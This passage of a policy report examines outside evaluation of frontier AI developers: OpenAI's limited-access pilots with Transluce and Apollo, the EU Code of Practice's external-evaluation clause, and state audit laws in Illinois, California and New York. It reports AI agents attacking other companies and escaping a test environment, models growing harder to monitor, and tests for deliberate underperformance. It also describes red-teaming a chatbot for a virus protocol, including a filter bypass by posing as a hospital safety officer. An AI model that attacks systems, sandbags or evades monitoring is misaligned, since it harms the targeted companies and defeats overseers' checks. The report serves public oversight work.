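The two fixed pilots also fall short of the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Models and safeguards change too quickly for the findings of a single visit to stay accurate, though Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure, provided that evaluators can extend them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. None of the four arrangements, as announced, includes unannounced visits, which the paper lists as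 an option.

The protections are better. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to agree beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection, and OpenAI's protocols address several of these. The paper also recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, that the developer have only a narrow right to redact, and that reports state whether redactions affect the conclusions. Transluce has editorial control, and both Transluce and Apollo can tell readers about the effect of redactions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. However, Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This is not the narrow right the paper recommends, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is nonpublic.

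Charnock and colleagues name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as a body that should hear serious or unresolved concerns, so the agreement with Transluce follows their advice on escalation. They also say that the developer should publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt, and that especially serious unresolved problems should eventually go to a government body. Transluce lists neither among its terms.

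### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. These statements make it hard to argue that OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most specific criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In her view, the assessors have very narrow scopes, and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack. She compared their position to that of an employee who can talk only to approved coworkers and can't use Slack. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator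 has overlooked.

The Slack restriction matters because old messages often contain the first signs of a problem. An evaluator who could search staff messages from June might have asked about the agents' message boards before the attack on Hugging Face. With access only to selected training records, the evaluator would have had to know in advance what to request.

Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI and one of the three dismissed researchers, objected that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He concluded that Altman had overpromised in his statement and that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. Korbak has a personal dispute with the company, but his distinction is sound, because an evaluator hired for a specific job can answer the question in its contract but is poorly placed to discover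 that the company should have asked a different one.

Mother Jones added that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) This objection is weaker, because a team studying a model's internals needs different tools from one studying its test results, and OpenAI can reasonably give them different access. The differences in the rules on publication and staff matter more. For example, the nature of Transluce's work does not explain why it cannot report on internal-only models.

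In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila pointed out that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek a statement from the company about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, argued that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for testing its key safety claims.

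The absence of standards explains why OpenAI might start carefully, but not the gap between the terms and Altman's pledge, since he made it when there were no standards either. Anthropic's October arrangement with METR also suggests that a company with similar secrets can offer something much closer to employee access. Ahmad argues more convincingly that an evaluator who already knows which claim to test may learn more from checkpoints and training records, which few outsiders have ever seen, than from thousands of office messages. But deep access to chosen material helps only with problems that OpenAI and its evaluators have already thought of.

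The evaluators treat the terms as a beginning. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader rights of access and disclosure. If Apollo had held out for the employee-equivalent access it had called necessary in September, it would have had to refuse the work, and none of its staff would have seen the training records. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he insists that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He found it significant that OpenAI cited the White House Accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the September pledge.

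### What has happened since

In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave the team unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding. It is unclear whether the article describes new cuts or the limits announced in November. New cuts would be more worrying because they would mean OpenAI could shrink an assessment after taking credit for it.

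If Apollo reports that it found no subversion in the records it saw, OpenAI may present this inconclusive result as reassurance, even though the missing records could contain evidence of subversion. Critics may instead treat every gap as a sign that OpenAI is hiding something. Apollo's right to explain its limits, including the questions it could not assess, is the best protection against both misreadings, provided that people read past the headline.

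The first evidence of how the clauses work will probably come from Transluce, whose six weeks were due to begin in early December and so should end in mid-January 2027. Apollo gave no starting date, but even if its team started on the day of the announcement, it would not finish until mid-March. Transluce's list of declined requests will be worth reading as closely as its findings, because OpenAI is due to negotiate access for the larger 2027 assessment at about the same time.

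## The EU Code of Practice and its external evaluation clause

OpenAI and the evaluators settled the terms of their November agreements between themselves. By signing the European Union's code of practice in 2025, OpenAI had already accepted a more general duty to use outside evaluators, and an EU regulator can check whether it does. The AI Act, the law behind the code, binds developers whether or not they sign the code.

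### What a developer gains by signing

Under the AI Act, every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Their developers must assess and reduce dangers such as biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the rules for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow them, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

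Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to test their models adversarially, but it does not require outsiders to do the testing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in such details. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

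A developer that signs the Code can show it is complying with the Act by following the Code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission in another way that it meets them. This gives the Code more force than the White House and Seoul pledges, which were not backed by law.

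### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on August 1, 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, one of three. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as supporting AI safety. It objected that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Since the duty to use outside evaluators is in the chapter xAI accepted, that duty cannot have been its main objection.

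Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He did not list those measures, so it is unclear whether outside evaluation was one of them. Meta took part in METR's four-company review in early 2026, which suggests that it objected more to the Code than to outside evaluators. The US government also criticized the arrangement and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

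### What Appendix 3.5 requires

At a minimum, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) also requires testing by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by the developer's own staff.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk they study and experience in testing models. They also need proper information security and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. To be independent, they must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer must not control their conclusions.

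The developer may still pay the evaluator if the evaluator does not depend on the money. Accenture would probably meet this condition when evaluating Anthropic, but its operational independence is less certain because it relies on Claude Code. The definition also protects only the evaluator's conclusions, so a contract that left those to the evaluator but let the developer block publication might satisfy it.

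The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluator's test prompts or the model's answers without permission, so a red-teamer who spent weeks writing prompts about dangerous viruses could reuse them on the next model.

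Appendix 3.5 gives external evaluators no right to publish their findings. The developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and publishes at most a summary, from which it may remove sensitive commercial information. A bad result from an external evaluator does not automatically block a release, because the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can demand the detailed results and disagree with that decision, but customers may never learn that an evaluator objected.

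### The two exceptions

A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well, which makes a competitor's closed model hard to use as the reference.

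Suppose the developer of the imagined chatbot wants to release a smaller, cheaper version. To avoid bringing in outsiders to test for biological risk, it must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new version could contribute to a biological disaster.
- The new version scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
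- It knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a version that improved only at hacking might need outside testing for cyber risks but not for biological ones. The exception is reasonable for minor updates, and a model that sets new records in the relevant field should not qualify. The exception's weakness is that the developer runs the comparison. Quick benchmarks could easily miss a new ability to plan a long laboratory project, and the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

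The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must then count the lack of an outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception exists because few organizations can do the work, but a developer could abuse it. Appendix 3.5 does not specify what terms the public call must offer. If a developer offered four days of testing and no helpful-only model, serious evaluators might not apply, and the developer could claim that nobody suitable was available. The AI Office could object that this breaches the duty to provide adequate access, but only if it asks what the developer offered.

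### How the clause survived the drafting

Industry groups wanted outside evaluation to be optional. They argued that it would be burdensome and unworkable, that qualified evaluators were scarce, and that requiring it went beyond the AI Act. The last argument had some basis, since Article 55 of the Act does not mention outside evaluators. Some groups also feared that developers would in practice need evaluators' approval to release a model.

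The second draft, from December 2024, met much of this criticism. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a decision tree that required external assessment before release only in residual cases. The draft also stated that such an assessment was not a "de facto preapproval". Organizations concerned with the long-term risks of AI still wanted it to be mandatory, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which would have to comply.

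Advocates disagreed about whether the third draft, published in March 2025, was an improvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the draft because it made exempting themselves from outside assessment harder for developers. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) thought the draft had weakened the requirement, because developers could still avoid it by citing their own expertise or an assessment of a "similarly safe" model. The two groups may have been comparing the draft with different earlier versions. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that industry bodies still called the outside assessments "burdensome".

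According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), there were discussions about removing the requirement, but the final version kept it. Neither exception in the final text lets a developer rely on its own expertise, so WITNESS's first complaint no longer applies. The exception for similarly safe models remains. Industry did not get the optional clause it wanted, but it avoided a rule requiring every new model to pass an outside evaluation.

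### How much access is "appropriate"?

The Code requires "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", access to the model's internal activity, gradients, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Under this definition, developers could claim to comply whether they offer only a chat window or nearly everything on the list.

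In their paper on model access, Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to make the term more concrete. Each level adds to the previous one and, in their view, corresponds to one of the standards in the Code's definition.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard in the Code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| **Model access** | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, and the ability to turn off filters | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Gradients, internal activity, custom training objectives and full access to the filters |
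| **Information** | Dangerous topics in the training data, the system prompt, broad statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Tool configurations and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | The makeup of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

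At the first level, a red-teamer could find the chatbot's obvious weaknesses and provide basic assurance about a minor update or a low-risk model. For example, she could show that the helpful-only version gives out a virus protocol when asked directly, though she could conclude little from a failed attempt.

The second level suits a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor. The red-teamer could fine-tune the chatbot on biology texts to estimate more reliably the most help it could give an attacker. The filters' responses would also show her which requests had almost got through, so she could base her next attacks on those.

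At the third level, she could look inside the chatbot for signs that it was deliberately underperforming and compare the developer's published scores with its full test transcripts. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for large increases in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the result. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried such methods on a closed model, but they think developers could clearly provide the second level.

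The Commission is not bound by this interpretation. The lowest standard is also partly circular, because the Code defines best practice as what developers accept as the best methods. If they all accepted weak outside testing, they could argue that weak testing was best practice. The 20-day example gives the AI Office a firmer basis for objecting, but developers have not always followed it. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after Anthropic had signed the Code.

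### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the one-year gap was meant to let developers work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

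The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate a model itself, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92 of the Act. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so an evaluator the developer did not choose could examine its model. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

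Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

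Even a €600 million fine may not always outweigh the benefits of an early release. This developer earns about €1.5 billion every four weeks. If waiting four weeks for an outside evaluation cost it 5 percent of that, or about €77 million, the fine would outweigh the delay only if the developer expected at least a 13 percent chance of being fined the full amount. It could avoid most of the delay by bringing evaluators in earlier. A ban on selling the model in the EU might cost the developer far more than the fine, so the Commission's power to restrict a model may be the stronger threat.

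Developers may also find it hard to wait out an investigation. Under draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission began cautiously. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the powers, warned that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also had to consider the US government's reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing"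 American companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before the public learned of them, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, and later explain the breach's root cause. The developer can write that explanation itself, and the Code does not require an outside investigation like the one METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI.

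The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. One set covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

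The next month, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from the same period that urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. By late November, the Commission had not publicly announced any of the measures the letter called for against a developer of general-purpose models.

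Checking those declarations takes skilled staff. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that unless the Office hired faster and paid more, it would lose talent to the UK institute. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel.

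The Act's scope is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could act once an unreleased model had attacked a European company.

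### Does the threat make developers hire evaluators?

A developer has good reason to prefer an evaluator it has chosen to the Commission's. It can negotiate dates, staff and redactions with its chosen evaluator, whereas an evaluation under Article 92 could lead directly to a fine. A credible outside report might also satisfy the AI Office before the Office decided to run its own tests. Developers learned from the August questions about external evaluations that the Office was interested in such reports.

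The agreements that followed do not clearly confirm this, although the timing fits. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators less than three weeks after the requests went out, and OpenAI announced four agreements in November. But both companies gave other reasons, and their evaluators are largely studying training and internal use, where the Commission has said it will mostly not apply its rules. A developer worried mainly about the EU would have put the effort into longer tests of the models it was about to sell.

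There is little sign that developers are doing this. SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026, a fifth of the time the Code gives as an example. One case is weak evidence, since other evaluators may have had longer and OpenAI could argue that SecureBio's methods needed less time. Still, OpenAI had signed the Code a year earlier, and the Commission could already impose fines when the model was released.

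The threat could also encourage weak reviews, because a developer that wants a report mainly to satisfy a regulator has a reason to hire a lenient evaluator and give it an easy task. The Code's independence rules help only if the AI Office examines the contracts and occasionally repeats the tests, as the technicians in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution measurements.

Outsiders can use the clause to compare developers even if the Commission takes no action. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the outside testing of eight developers with the clause's requirements, including Meta and three Chinese companies, none of which had signed the Code. The AI Office could provide much better evidence by publishing which evaluators tested each new model, for how long and with what level of access. If outside testing became longer and deeper for models released after August 2026, and changed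 more in the pre-release tests Europe requires than in voluntary work on internal models, the threat of enforcement would be a likely cause.

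## Audit laws in Illinois, California and New York

Signing the European code is optional, but since 2024 American state legislators have tried to require outside audits by law. California's governor vetoed the first attempt, and two later bills, in California and New York, became law only after their audit clauses were removed. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. These audits start in 2028 and check whether a developer has complied with the law, which might not involve attacking a model.

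### How three bills lost their audits

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. From January 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor would have checked whether the developer met its duties under the bill, which included being able to shut its model down completely and taking reasonable care to stop it from causing a catastrophe. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to meet these duties.

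These duties drew most of the opposition. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Other critics feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. After legislators adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September, raising two objections that did not concern the audit. He said that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models proved just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

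Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. A version from July 2025 delayed the audit until 2030 and limited it largely to whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Trade groups still opposed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final round of amendments removed the audit clause. Amendments don't include reasons, so it is hard to tell which objection led to the removal.

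Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in its report on each new model to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so, much as it could under the Seoul commitments.

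An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, but its sponsors removed the clause before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes that replaced much of the text with California's wording, and described the result as a common benchmark for the two states. That aim made the audit requirement unlikely to return, because it would have made New York's law stricter than California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

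### What the Illinois audit checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions and structure of California's and New York's laws but adds the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of those laws has an equivalent.

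The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but it includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A covered developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

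The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model before or at its release, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The section also covers models that only the developer's staff use. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments. The European code, by contrast, ties its full risk assessment to the sale of a model.

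Suppose the imagined chatbot's developer promises in its framework to put 300 biology questions to every version before release and to add a filter to any version that answers more than half correctly. The auditor compares the test records with the release dates and checks that the filter was on. If the developer retrained the chatbot after its last test and then released it, she reports a deviation. But she does not have to ask the chatbot for a virus protocol herself. The developer may have done everything it promised even if the 300 questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, or the filter fails when someone poses as a hospital safety officer.

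The act does not prohibit adversarial testing. The auditor has access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which may one day include attacking models. A developer could also promise outside red-teaming in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that it took place. Developers promise little of this kind in their current frameworks. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible". An auditor would find it hard to conclude that a company had broken such a promise. The act may even encourage vague wording, because a developer can be fined for breaking a specific promise it did not have to make.

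The auditor also need not check some of the act's requirements, because they are in sections the audit doesn't cover. These include developers' duties to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours and not to punish certain employees for warning the authorities.

### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. The Illinois law prohibits making the payment depend on the results. It also bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other, but it does not define "financial interest". If the term means only shares and similar stakes, Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite the products they sell together, but a broader reading could exclude Accenture.

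The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report must describe her methods, list everyone who took part in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry her signature.

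The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It keeps the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

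The state can ask to see the report, but the act allows redactions in the copy it receives. The act also exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The act does not explicitly give the auditor a right to publish anything herself or to tell readers that a redaction changed the meaning of her findings. METR negotiated that right in its review of Anthropic, and an Illinois auditor would have to do the same because the act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements.

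### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit, breaking its own framework, hiding an incident or misleading the public. An unfavorable audit carries no separate penalty, but it could give the attorney general a signed account of a violation.

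These sums are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 percent of that revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3 percent. The attorney general could bring several violations together, and a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could drive customers away. Still, a developer that expected an honest audit to be very damaging might prefer to pay the penalty. Illinois also cannot stop a release over an auditor's findings.

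The act requires developers to share the state's costs of administering it, much as banks pay for their own supervision, but these fees do not pay for the auditors.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

The Daily Herald reported that both companies supported SB 315. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, although the two bills describe the audit in very similar terms.

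The audit requirement changed less between SB 1047 and the Illinois act than the other terms did. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits for failing to prevent catastrophe, whereas the Illinois act mostly requires them to write down their own precautions and follow them. It gives private citizens no right to sue for violations. A developer that already complies with California's law will have done much of what the Illinois act requires. The act also prevents Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models. OpenAI probably found these terms much easier to accept, though this does not prove that they decided its position. A compulsory audit also applies to competitors that would refuse a voluntary one.

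Anthropic had asked for more than Illinois enacted. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the company's position changed. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

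A framework that Anthropic published with his essay would give evaluators the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own review, saying whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. This is much closer to adversarial review than the Illinois audit is, so Anthropic's support for SB 315 doesn't suggest that it thought a compliance audit was enough.

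### How deep a statutory audit could go

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep access to nonpublic information and would consider the company as a whole. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The Illinois act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

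Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, she relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organization. At the fourth, she could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They say the most advanced developers should soon reach the second, which requires more nonpublic information and a broader look at the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

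Illinois sets no such level. An ambitious auditor, who has access to documents and must assess internal controls, could do much of what the second level requires. A less ambitious one could check the developer's files against a list of the act's requirements and learn very little about its models, which is the kind of "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn auditing could become. Either report would probably satisfy the act, and readers would have to tell them apart by the section on methods.

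An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. An Illinois auditor who finished in March would have no duty to return if the developer released a far more capable model in April. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They also recommend continuous automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

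They also want a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one for auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Illinois has no comparable body. California has begun to build parts of one, although the state does not require frontier developers to be audited.

### From liability protection to recognized verifiers

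Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for recognizing expert verifiers. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates auditors more generally.

SB 813 began in 2025 as a very different proposal, under which state-approved private bodies would have certified AI models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developer of a certified model from civil liability. If someone used the chatbot's virus protocol to poison a town and the victims sued, the developer could have presented its certificate as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, though the victims could still have tried to prove otherwise.

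The offer was meant to attract developers that no law could force into verification. Courts also have little experience in judging whether an AI company has been careful, so a standard set by experts might have made lawsuits more predictable. Critics feared that developers would be buying immunity. A certificate that could defeat a lawsuit might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the good publicity from an ordinary audit report, so developers would have had a much stronger incentive than usual to look for a lenient certifier. The people harmed by a bad certificate would have had no part in choosing who issued it.

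Victims suing for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the size of this advantage would have depended on how much evidence the courts demanded to overcome the presumption. But the developer holds most of that evidence, so even a modest extra burden could have stopped some victims from suing.

By June 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. Instead, it would have created a seven-member state commission to write minimum standards for compliance with the law and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond it. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, and one of its representatives co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. AI safety groups supported the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it. The legislature later removed the commission and its standards.

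The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), now contains only a procedure for deciding who counts as an "independent verification organization". By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for applicants and procedures for suspending or removing organizations that misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest. Applicants must show technical expertise and describe the tests they plan to use. They may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and they must reach their conclusions free from the company's control. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

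A recognized verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its own methods, funding and governance. The report need not include what the verifier found at any developer, so legislators might not learn from it that a chatbot had failed a test.

No developer has to hire a verifier. If a developer undergoes an audit under a standard identified through this process and is later sued over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can consider it alongside other evidence. The clause does not mention whether the developer passed, so victims could use a damaging report just as the developer could use a favorable one. A favorable audit can still help a developer, but much less than the original presumption would have. The fear that developers could buy immunity therefore applies only weakly to the final law.

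### What California requires of auditors

AB 1405 affects more auditors than SB 813 because it makes registration compulsory. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without joining a state registry. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Ordinary red-teaming, in which a tester only tries to get a virus protocol from a chatbot, does not obviously fit this definition. But a nonprofit that checked whether a developer was following the framework required by SB 53 might have to register, even if it worked for free.

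Auditors must tell the state which standards they use and what supports any claim that their methods are accurate. Their reports must cover the scope and results of the audit, suggest repairs where appropriate, and describe any material gaps in the access or evidence they received. The last requirement would also suit many of the voluntary reviews, because a developer could not withhold logs and then buy a clean report that didn't mention it. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

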